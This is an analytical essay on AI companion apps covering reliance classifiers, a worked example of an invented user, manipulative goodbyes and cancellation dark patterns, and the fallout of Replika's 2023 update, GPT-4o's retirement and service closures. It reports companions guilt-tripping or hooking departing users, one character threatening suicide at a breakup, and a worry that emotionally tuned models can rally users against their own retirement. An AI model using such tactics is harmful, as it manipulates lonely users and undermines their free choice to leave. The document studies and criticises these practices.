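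A model that refused everything would pass most of these tests. OpenAI therefore also measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests, and reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer of them than its predecessors did and adds fewer judgmental caveats. That measure covers sensitive topics in general, so a companion developer needs a similar one built from affectionate messages that deserve a friendly answer and no warning, such as "I'm so glad I met you."

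Human graders are still needed to check the AI graders' judgments. Clinicians are well placed to notice replies that feed dependence, and people who use companions may be better at noticing replies that would hurt the user. A sensible panel would include both groups and record where they disagree.

### What a flag is worth

Some companies also run a classifier over real conversations to find users who may be becoming reliant. If such reliance is rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag users who aren't becoming reliant.

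Suppose that 0.15% of users are emotionally reliant, as OpenAI estimated, and that the classifier catches 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). The last two figures are invented. Among a million users, the classifier flags 1,425 of the 1,500 who are reliant and 9,985 of the 998,500 who are not. About one in eight of those 11,410 flags is correct.

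| Case, per million users | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% reliant, 99% specificity | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% reliant, 99.9% specificity | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |
| 5% reliant, 99% specificity | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten greatly improves the result, while catching the last 5% of reliant users would barely change it. The last row could describe a dedicated romance app, where more users might be reliant. There, five out of six users flagged by the same classifier would be reliant, so a company can't copy another product's response without checking how common the problem is among its own users.

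OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote and compares it to screening for a rare disease. Its detector presumably raises fewer false alarms than the hypothetical one. If it wrongly flagged 1% of users, it would flag more than 1% in total, and OpenAI could have reached 0.15% only by correcting for the errors.

When seven in eight flags for dependence are wrong, the companion should respond in a way that wrongly flagged users won't mind, such as asking "Who else have you seen this week?" Saying "I'm worried you're becoming dependent on me" would insult most of the people who received it, and locking their accounts would punish them. Signs of suicide risk call for a different approach, because failing to ask someone who is at risk can lead to their death, while asking someone who isn't does little harm.

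A second flag a month later strengthens the evidence, but less than it appears to, because someone writing a romance novel with the AI will trigger the same false alarm every time. The user's answer to a mild question is better evidence than either flag.

### One relationship over six weeks

Martin, an invented user, is 46 and recently divorced. He talks most evenings to June, an AI friend in an app for adults that offers friendship but not romance.

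In the first week he tells June that he looks forward to their chats, and signs off with "night, love". This is affection, and June doesn't need to comment on it. She wishes him goodnight and good luck with the plumber, but doesn't call him "love" back, because then she would be the one moving the friendship towards romance.

In the second week he suggests role-playing a dinner date. The app doesn't offer this, so June declines and stays friendly: "I don't do dates, even pretend ones. I could help you plan a real dinner, though. Who'd you cook for?" Agreeing once because it's only a story would make the next refusal confusing. The app stores the limit in June's memory.

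In the third week, Martin writes to June, his AI companion, at one in the morning that his ex-wife is seeing someone. June replies that she wishes she could hold him, which he hadn't asked for, and he answers, "I wish you could too." The mistake is June's, and she should take it back at once: "I shouldn't have said that. I'm an AI and I can't hold anyone. That's hard news to get, though. Did she tell you herself?" The developer should record her remark as a product fault and shouldn't count Martin's answer as escalation.

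In the fourth week he asks for sexual messages. June says no in one sentence and asks what's on his mind. He admits he's afraid nobody will ever want him again, and they talk frankly about that for half an hour. A word filter would have ended the conversation when he asked for the messages, before this more useful discussion could happen.

In the fifth week Martin writes, "You're the only one who gets me," and the classifier flags his account. June asks who else has been around lately, without mentioning the flag. Martin says he has skipped Sunday lunch at his brother's three times because he'd rather talk to her. Now that he has told her this himself, June can be direct. She says, "Three Sundays is a lot, and I'd be a bad reason to miss them. What's putting you off?" Martin says his sister-in-law keeps asking about the divorce, so June helps him write a text asking his brother to keep her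 off the subject.

He goes to lunch in the sixth week, hates the first hour and stays for four hours. That night he asks June to promise she'll never leave. She tells him she can't, because the company could change or close the app, and asks whether he's going again next Sunday. If he had cancelled a fourth time, June should have raised it again and suggested that he talk to his doctor. She shouldn't have ended the friendship to make him go, since he might then have had neither June nor his brother to talk to.

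## Letting the user leave

Users can find it hard to leave a companion, whether they want to close the chat and sleep, take a few weeks off, cancel a subscription or delete the companion for good. Each of these should be easy, but on many companion apps at least one isn't.

### Why the relationship doesn't end by itself

Human relationships often end without anyone planning it. People move away, have children, fall out or die. An AI companion doesn't get busy, tired or old. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "absence of natural endpoints". The user has to decide to stop, and then keep to that decision while the companion is still one tap away.

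Their paper proposes causes and harms for other researchers to test. For example, teams that release products quickly may never see the later years of a relationship. Designers may also satisfy people's immediate wants in ways that undermine their long-term goals, which the paper compares to handing a cigarette to someone trying to quit.

One likely harm is guilt. Knox and colleagues quote a Reddit post by a Replika user who had realised that the companion's existence seemed to depend on their visits. The user had read that deleting the account would erase the companion, and wanted to be sure she could go on alone.

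A developer could design the relationship to end. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved out, which was kinder to children than having the pet die of neglect. But a planned ending would take the companion away from people who want to keep it, and Knox and colleagues accept that the ways human relationships end may be no less harmful than a companion that lasts forever. Making it easy for users to end the relationship themselves would let those who want to keep their companion do so.

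There is some evidence that endings go better when people choose them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about losing or leaving a companion. People who had ended the relationship themselves tended to write about it as finished, while those whose companion had changed in an update often kept trying to repair it. Choosing to leave could still hurt. A married parent who uninstalled an app to protect their family life wrote, "Now I feel empty." The posts can't show that having the choice made the difference, because people who manage to leave may already have been more ready to leave.

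### What companions say to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at three sets of chats and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the software can detect that they are about to leave while it still has time to change their mind.

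The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people judged each reply and found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellbeing app. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%.

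That figure includes some mild replies. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and friends often say "You're leaving already?" to each other. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of these may be possessive because a user wrote them that way. The companies still chose to publish and promote them.

To test whether such lines work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

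| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
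| Neediness ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that such tactics increased engagement up to 14-fold. That figure is for the number of messages, which was close to zero to begin with. The most effective tactic kept users for about 80 more seconds. That is little time to lose in one evening, but it took only a single sentence to keep people who had just said they were leaving.

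In questionnaires afterwards, curiosity accounted for much of the hook's effect, while enjoyment and guilt accounted for none of it. Angrier people sent more messages but didn't stay longer, which fits with people pausing to tell Jessie off. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

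A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an existing bond. Guilt might need one, but nobody in these experiments had known Jessie for more than fifteen minutes. The Replika user's post suggests that guilt could matter much more after a year.

### Breaking up

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied people in longer relationships. They spent about an hour interviewing each of 16 people who were 18 to 25 when they began a romance with an AI, and 13 of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the relationships had ended. Their earlier paper on AI romance also describes 16 emerging adults, so the two papers may report on the same people.

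One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", she said. When she logged back in years later to take part in a study, the companion told her it had missed her. A man who tried to give up Kindroid went back because its characters' moving faces seemed so alive.

In the worst case, a woman was in a relationship with a Character.AI character that another user had based on someone in a book. It became possessive, told her what not to wear, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up with it. She knew it wasn't a real person but was frightened anyway, and she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

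Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by using people's impulse to look after a relationship. They conclude that companions are "designed to hold on tightly", but their evidence shows only what the companions said, not what the companies intended. They don't count how many of the 16 encountered each behaviour, though even one suicide threat at a break-up is enough to require a fix.

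### Cancelling and staying away

An app can be hard to leave even if its companion says goodbye nicely. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi for the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. One researcher followed a script to sign up to each app, buy a subscription, cancel it, and check what the app did after 4 and 25 hours of absence. Two researchers then reviewed the recordings separately.

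They found 276 dark patterns, which are designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Of these, 87 involved unclear, missing or misleading information, 100 involved skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X, and 89 were of other kinds. The total doesn't measure how harmful each app is, because a tiny X counts the same as a false claim and an app with more screens has more places where dark patterns can appear.

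Most of the 276 concern selling things, but several findings relate directly to leaving. Four of the five apps were unclear about how to unsubscribe. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

The researchers also told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. HiWaifu's tried to make them feel mildly guilty but walked away, and Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single replies, so they don't show how often each app responds this way. A user who has decided to leave shouldn't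 have to justify it to the companion.

### Who gains when users stay

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, adverts and extras, all of which depend on people coming back. The Dublin lab argues in its July 2026 policy brief that this gives companies a reason to use attachment as a "lock-in". One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO who angrily blocked her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more.

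The way an app makes money doesn't fully explain how often it uses manipulative goodbyes. Of the five apps that used them, Chai had the lowest rate, even though it showed adverts. These lines can also persist without anyone at the company ordering them, because a team that tests two versions of a companion and keeps the one people use for more minutes will tend to keep the manipulative goodbyes.

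The risk of losing customers may not be enough to stop companies from using these tactics. In De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the goodbyes and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy one and 74 after the one in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. After the hook it was 43, not significantly different from neutral. Companies therefore have a reason to drop the needy and forceful goodbyes, but much less reason to drop the hook, which keeps people longest.

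Altman has said OpenAI isn't trying to maximise usage when it lets ChatGPT act like a friend. Outsiders can check such statements by saying goodbye to the product and seeing how it responds.

According to Latham & Watkins, China's Interim Measures require providers to offer convenient ways to exit, such as a button, a voice command or a typed keyword. When a user asks to exit, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. A hook to keep the user talking would presumably break this rule. It is less clear whether an ordinary "goodnight" counts as a request to exit, but a company would be wise to treat it as one.

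### How a companion should handle an exit

When the user says goodnight, the companion should answer once, in its usual voice, without asking a question or raising a new subject: "Night, Sam. Good luck with the interview." If it has something the user needs to know, it should say it outright, as in "Night. You asked me to remind you about your 8 a.m. tablet." Announcing that there is one more thing would create the curiosity that kept people talking to Jessie.

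Chen and Hiniker count it as coaxing when one companion told a student to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night. That seems too strict for a single occasion, since friends say the same thing. But if the companion says it every morning, the user is expected back every night.

The exception is a user who has hinted at suicide, because the companion then has to ask about it before they go.

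If a user says they want two weeks away, the companion could reply, "Good idea. I won't message you until you write, and nothing here needs looking after." The app must make this true by stopping notifications, daily rewards and messages from the character. It could also offer to pause the subscription. When the user returns, "Hello again, what have you been up to?" is better than "I've missed you."

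Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion say, "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." This suits an evening out, but it would be unhelpful to someone trying to use the companion less. They also suggest that the companion say it feels calm knowing that the user is strengthening other relationships, but nobody can confirm that it has this feeling.

If the user mentions cancelling, the character should say where to do it: "You can cancel under Settings, then Subscription. It'll show you the date your access ends." The character shouldn't appear on the cancellation screen, and cancelling should take no more steps than subscribing did. The app should warn people that uninstalling it may not stop the payments or delete their chats. If the company wants to know why someone left, it can ask in an optional form after the cancellation goes through.

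Before a deletion, the app should explain what it will erase and what the company will keep and for how long, and it should offer a copy of the chats. One neutral confirmation is reasonable because deletion can be permanent. Some users will want a last conversation and others won't, so the app shouldn't require one. If the user tells the companion they're leaving, it could say, "Okay. You don't owe me a reason, and you don't need to stay for my sake. You'll still have what you worked out about your sister."

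Whether to have a waiting period before deletion is harder to decide. It protects someone who deletes a companion in a bad moment, but it also makes returning easier for someone who is trying to stay away. One person in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study had made strict rules against returning to the chat, sending "one last message" or using a replacement character. The app could let users choose between immediate deletion and two weeks to change their mind. In either case, the company should send nothing designed to bring them back.

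### How to audit it

De Freitas and colleagues' method is easy to copy. A tester opens new accounts, chats briefly, says goodbye in varied ways, and has two people judge the replies separately. If they find no manipulation in 200 goodbyes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, someone who says goodnight every night would get about five manipulative replies a year.

Testing only new accounts also misses the users who find leaving hardest. The tester should repeat the test on accounts with months of affectionate history, and say goodbye a second time whenever the companion ignores the first. They should also test popular characters written by users, particularly jealous ones. In a story that an adult has chosen, a jealous vampire may beg another character to stay, but when the user signs off, the company's rule about goodbyes should override the character's instructions.

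The tester can follow the Dublin script for the rest of the app by counting the steps needed to subscribe and to cancel, announcing a break, and logging everything the app sends over the next two weeks. The company can also track how long people stay after saying goodbye. If that time rises after an update, someone should read the replies before anyone reports the increase as a success.

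## Changing a companion that users are attached to

Users can lose a companion overnight if the company changes the model, filters or instructions behind it. The app and the companion's name stay the same, but the replies sound as if someone else wrote them. The best-documented cases are Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, first in 2025 and then permanently in 2026.

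### Replika in 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, giving its developer, Luka, 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), Luka then tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them first.

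Subscribers had paid for erotic role-play, but companions that once welcomed their advances now answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why, or how long it would last. Some wrote of sudden sexual rejection and heartbreak, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Users who had never paid for the feature also said that their companion's personality had changed.

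On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version, including its role-play. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

Luka had to start checking ages, but the order applied to Italy and didn't prevent the company from telling adults elsewhere what it was doing and why, even on the day of the change.

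### Why an update can feel like a death

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on earlier research in which people thought a change in someone's morals or personality threatened that person's identity more than memory loss did. An update can therefore keep every stored memory and still leave a user feeling that the companion is gone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a ChatGPT user who had an "AI family" on GPT-4o. The user wrote that the family would have the old memories on GPT-5, but "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with".

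De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing seven things, including their Replika, their favourite app and a pet. For each, they measured how disappointed users would be and how much they would mourn, asking both whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. On a 100-point scale, losing Replika was about as disappointing as losing a favourite app (75 for each). But users said they would mourn Replika (64) more than anything else on the list except a pet (75). These users came from Replika's official online communities, so they were probably keener than most.

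The researchers then analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the change, people wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards they wrote 141 negative and 60 positive ones. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update. The share of posts containing terms such as "I feel alone" rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, which the researchers took as a sign that users had come to value the product less.

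Software labelled these posts, and it made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had classed as sad and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. The figures also describe the overall mood on the forum, so they can't show how many users suffered.

For stronger evidence of cause, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Each person imagined an update after which their companion either stayed the same or turned cold and rejected them. Half also read that they could return to the old version. Everyone then answered two questions each on mourning, devaluation and identity discontinuity. The average mourning scores, out of 100, were:

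| | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |

The option to return helped, but people still mourned far more than if nothing had changed. The option also increased mourning when the companion had not changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

In another experiment, a technical improvement upset people too. Some participants read that their companion could now love more than 600 other users at once. Their mourning scores averaged 40, compared with 14 for people whose companion stayed the same. Among participants who read that their companion now understood language better, the average was only 21. Nobody in these experiments lost anything, so the scores measure what people expect to feel.

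### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older model for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Sam Altman restored the model for paying customers, writing "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

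The restored version didn't always behave as before. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A man interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* said that OpenAI had "lobotomized" the romantic persona he had spent months building. He used to talk to her freely, but she had started replying, "Well, we can't talk about that right now".

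On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had better personalities and adjustable warmth. Some users were romantically attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI could easily have avoided retiring it the day before Valentine's Day.

The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but that assumption looks low given ChatGPT's 900 million or more weekly users, so the true number may have been several times higher. OpenAI had also restored the model only for paying customers, so the share must have been larger among people who could choose it. A low percentage doesn't show how much the remaining users would mind the change.

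### What the protesters asked for

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some posts did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished they had been given "a chance to say goodbye".

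Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private grievances into a campaign about rights. Of the 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", 52% also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about choice. But the first group is tiny, and someone who writes "forced" is already partly making an argument about rights. The 1,482 posts also came from 381 accounts, so a few determined people could have shaped the results.

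Wu followed the protest until March 2026, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages and labelling them with a small OpenAI model. Of the posts that contained a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself, listen or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. A fairer transition, such as more notice or an adequate replacement, was the demand in 12%, and compensation or similar redress in only 1%. These shares are rough because Wu hasn't finished checking the labels against human judgment. If they are roughly right, a company could meet many of the demands without keeping the old model.

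Posting peaked around the final retirement, even though users had known the date for two weeks. The advance notice evidently didn't prevent a protest, and may have given users time to organise one. We can't tell from the number of posts whether users would have been more distressed without the notice.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a comparison of the two companies' changes. Both changes led to more negative posts, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that they had lost the companion's persona entirely. This fits surveys in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close relative, while ChatGPT users ranked it below every human relationship. But typical ChatGPT users' answers are a poor guide to how someone in love with GPT-4o feels. After both changes, people who described the chatbot as an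 attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health and to long for the old version.

### Grief that other people don't recognise

Someone whose companion has changed may have nobody to tell. Friends don't send condolences, employers don't give time off, and people may joke about it if it comes up. This is called disenfranchised grief, and it can further isolate people who turned to a companion because they were lonely.

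The loss is also ambiguous, because the companion still answers when the user types. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed the change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One user described being unable to stop feeding old conversations and letters to a new version, despite knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". People who saw the change as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on.

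This seems to conflict with the experiment in which people mourned less when the company offered a version they could return to. But the user with the archives had no such version and could only hope for one. OpenAI's reversal in August may have encouraged similar hope in February, since protest had worked once before.

It is unknown how often users' grief over a changed or lost companion amounts to illness. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of dependence on companions and of what happens when companions are changed or lost. Users reported crying, insomnia, anxiety and depressive symptoms, but largely in their own writing or in interviews, without formal diagnoses. The review also found no proof that the changes caused the distress.

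Clinicians' advice is still fairly general. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, expects some users to grieve as they would for a friend, because "they're losing their support system". Alcívar Ponce and colleagues advise clinicians to consider the distress alongside the person's loneliness and isolation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who are designers rather than clinicians, recommend the dual process model, a standard account of bereavement in which people recover by alternating between facing the loss and getting on with the rest of life.

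A therapist or friend could ask what the companion did for the person. Someone who talked to it after every night shift needs company at six in the morning, while someone who relied on it for medication reminders needs another way to get them. It rarely helps to begin by explaining that the companion was software, since the person may already know that. One person who was grieving wrote, "I know she was just lines of code."

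### Users who rebuild the companion

Some people try to move a companion to another model by copying over its memories, description and old conversations. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of China's regulatory transition, found that users wanted the companion to draw on their shared past in conversation and keep its recognisable manner. One user reported that after the move, a companion still knew details from earlier chats and talked naturally. Another found that their companion's manner had changed. According to the study, even an identical prompt can produce unfamiliar behaviour on a different model.

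When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users set up their own versions through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use its models directly. But Wu points out that OpenAI removed the API version closest to ChatGPT's on February 17, and that the latest fixed copy still available was from November 2024. Users could rebuild something like their companion on that older model, but without later changes they may have grown used to.

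Rebuilding a companion is less common than the press coverage might suggest. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, and Lai found few accounts of migration, which she attributes to users seeing the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. A home-made version can be less safe, because it may lack protections that ChatGPT adds around the model, such as switching sensitive conversations to a different model. A company that retires a model to protect its most attached users should expect some of them to end up with less protection than before.

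### The case for changing it, and the case against doing so suddenly

There were serious reasons to stop offering GPT-4o. OpenAI had rolled back one update to the model for being too flattering, and clinicians later judged its replies in difficult conversations worse than those of an updated GPT-5. GPT-4o was also the default model when Adam Raine died, and his parents' lawsuit blames ChatGPT. Their claim is unproven, and OpenAI's retirement notice doesn't mention lawsuits. But a company that believes a model endangers some users shouldn't keep offering it just because others love it.

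*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself dangerous, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Protest alone is weak evidence of this danger, since people also protest when a town closes its library. But if a model can influence users this way, a company can't judge its safety by how many people want it back.

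Sudden changes also seem to harm users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms and tracked language in the related Reddit communities. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately after a disruption. Reactions were worse on several measures when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship and when the company did less to help users through it.

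These results probably make changes look worse than they usually are. The researchers included a change only if it cut off access altogether or had already provoked a documented negative reaction, so they left out updates that nobody minded. They also measured what communities wrote, and a rise in suicidal language in a forum doesn't show how many people attempted suicide. Even so, a company that plans a major change should be prepared for a few users to be at risk.

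A sceptic replying to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that there is no need to end a chat humanely and that companies should teach users to stop treating the software as a person. Teaching this might prevent some attachments, but it comes too late for people who are already attached, and the company may have spent years profiting from their attachment.

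The two cases are compatible, because one concerns whether to make a change and the other concerns how to make it. Danger can justify removing a behaviour immediately, but it seldom justifies not telling users. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4o for another six months after restoring it, so it evidently didn't consider the model too dangerous to keep available for a while, and it could have given users far more than two weeks' notice before retiring it.

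### How to make the change

A company should first decide how urgent the change is by asking what would probably happen if it waited a month. An update often includes both urgent and optional changes, which the company can separate.

| Planned change | Urgency | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a companion from sending sexual messages to a child | Immediate | Block them now and explain the same day |
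| Replace a model that sometimes encourages delusions | Partly urgent | Restrict the dangerous replies now and give notice of the replacement |
| Withdraw romance from adults who already have it | Usually low | Give long notice and let current users keep it for a time |
| Move to a cheaper model | Low | Run both models side by side before switching |

Before changing the companion, the company can estimate the risk using the four dimensions that Do and colleagues propose: how much of the relationship the change disrupts, how vulnerable the users are, how poorly the company has communicated, and how little help it offers with the transition. Even when the company can't avoid the change, it can communicate better and offer more help.

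Before changing a companion, the company should tell users what will change, when, and whether the change is permanent. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when the researchers warned them before ending an immersive conversation with an AI, and the most attached people benefited most. The experiment doesn't show how much notice to give, but a month seems a reasonable minimum for replacing a model that people treat as a partner, since some will want to save conversations, say goodbye or arrange other support. The company should not give the notice in the companion's voice, because that could feel like a break-up.

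The company should then keep as much of the companion's memory and manner as is safe. People who use companions can compare the old and new models' replies to the same messages and say whether both sound like the same character. If the new model is kinder about the user's drinking but has lost its dry humour, the team can try to restore the humour without restoring the old advice. If the old version is safe, it is worth letting users return to it until a fixed date, so that they aren't left with a vague hope of keeping it. The experiment above suggests not offering this option for minor updates.

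The model must be able to tell users the truth about the change. A new model has no record that it replaced another, so the company has to put the facts in its instructions. Otherwise a user who writes, "You're different today. Are you still Rui?" may get "Of course I'm the same!" or, worse, a story about being trapped. Some users already believe that a company has locked the real companion away, and a character that plays along could keep them trying to rescue it.

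A better reply would be: "You're right, something changed. The company replaced the model behind me yesterday, so I may sound different. I still have the notes you saved, but the old model isn't coming back. You didn't do anything wrong. What feels most different?" This reply lets the user decide whether the companion is still Rui. If ChatGPT or a similar service switches models mid-conversation, it should show a short label to tell the user, who may otherwise take the new tone as a rejection.

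Support should start on the day of the change. The company can offer readable copies of old chats, a page that explains the change, staff who can answer questions, and a route to crisis services. It should also refund people who paid in advance for something it is removing. Replika sold annual and lifetime subscriptions, which helps explain the many posts about refunds. Employees shouldn't mock users. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon".

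Finally, the company should measure users' distress before and after the change. If the change isn't urgent, it can move a random tenth of users first, survey them and a similar group still on the old version, and pause if the first group is doing much worse. The survey should distinguish disappointment from mourning and cover whether the companion still feels like the same individual. It should also cover sleep and thoughts of self-harm, with someone ready to respond to the answers. A second survey a month later would show who hasn't recovered.

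The company should also keep a public record of changes so that users can tell a real change from ordinary variation in the companion's replies. In the Reddit community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, users reported that a companion's personality drifted even when the model version stayed the same.

### When safety allows no notice

If a company learns that its romantic companion has been encouraging suicidal users to "join" it, the company should stop those replies within hours, even if the fix makes the companion sound clumsy. It should not wait a month to give users time to prepare for the change.

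The company can still limit what it removes. If the fault appears only in conversations about death, the company can switch those to a safer model and leave the rest of the relationship unchanged. If it can't isolate the fault, it may have to suspend the romantic role for everyone until it can.

The company should tell users as soon as the fix is live. The message might be: "Tonight we stopped your companion from talking about some subjects because its replies were putting people in danger. Nothing you did caused this. Your chats and saved memories are safe, and we'll tell you by noon on Monday whether the change is permanent." The company should also put these facts in the companion's instructions so that it doesn't deny the change or invent a reason for it. Since some of these users may already be suicidal, the company should have staff on duty that night and contact those who received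 the dangerous replies.

On Monday the company should report what it knows, even if it knows only that it needs another week. If the change is permanent, it should say so and offer the copies, refunds and support that it had no time to prepare earlier. If it can restore the companion safely, it should explain what will be different. It shouldn't bring back the dangerous version because users are angry, or hint that it might.

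## Closing a companion service

When a company closes a companion service, users can no longer talk to the companion, whereas users who dislike an update can still complain to the new version. The loss is clearer after a closure, and people who see a loss as final tend to move on sooner, but only if they know it is coming and can keep what they want from the relationship.

### Soulmate and the Chinese apps

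The companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, a few months after Replika removed erotic role-play. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that Soulmate's users organised digital funerals. They also summarise a study of the shutdown by Jaime Banks, who found that users moved between seeing it as a company withdrawing a technology, as a breakup, and as a death.

A user who feels they have lost a piece of software wants a refund and perhaps a replacement, while one who feels bereaved may find the offer of a replacement insulting. The same user can feel both ways within a week, so a closing notice has to cover refunds without treating the closure as only a billing matter. The funerals don't show how many users grieved, since people who didn't mind had no reason to hold one.

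Three years later, several large Chinese companies closed companion services to comply with the Interim Measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among them. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She never got to say goodbye and cried for days. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said.

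Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, and some urged people to phone the authorities and the companies. Others tried to bring their partners back by uploading old chats to different apps, so at least some people had saved copies of their chats. Li said the app ByteDance offered as a replacement wasn't the same.

Neither account gives the number of days' notice users had, and Li's experience can't show that all three Chinese companies closed without warning. But the government had issued the Measures 96 days before they took effect. The companies needed some of that time to work out what the rules required, but a company that decided to close by mid-June could have given its users a month's notice, which is long enough to save two years of messages and say goodbye.

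### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's users had more warning, but they didn't know whether the service would close. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, an American legal process that lets a business keep running while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. It told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform going, and would otherwise wind it down.

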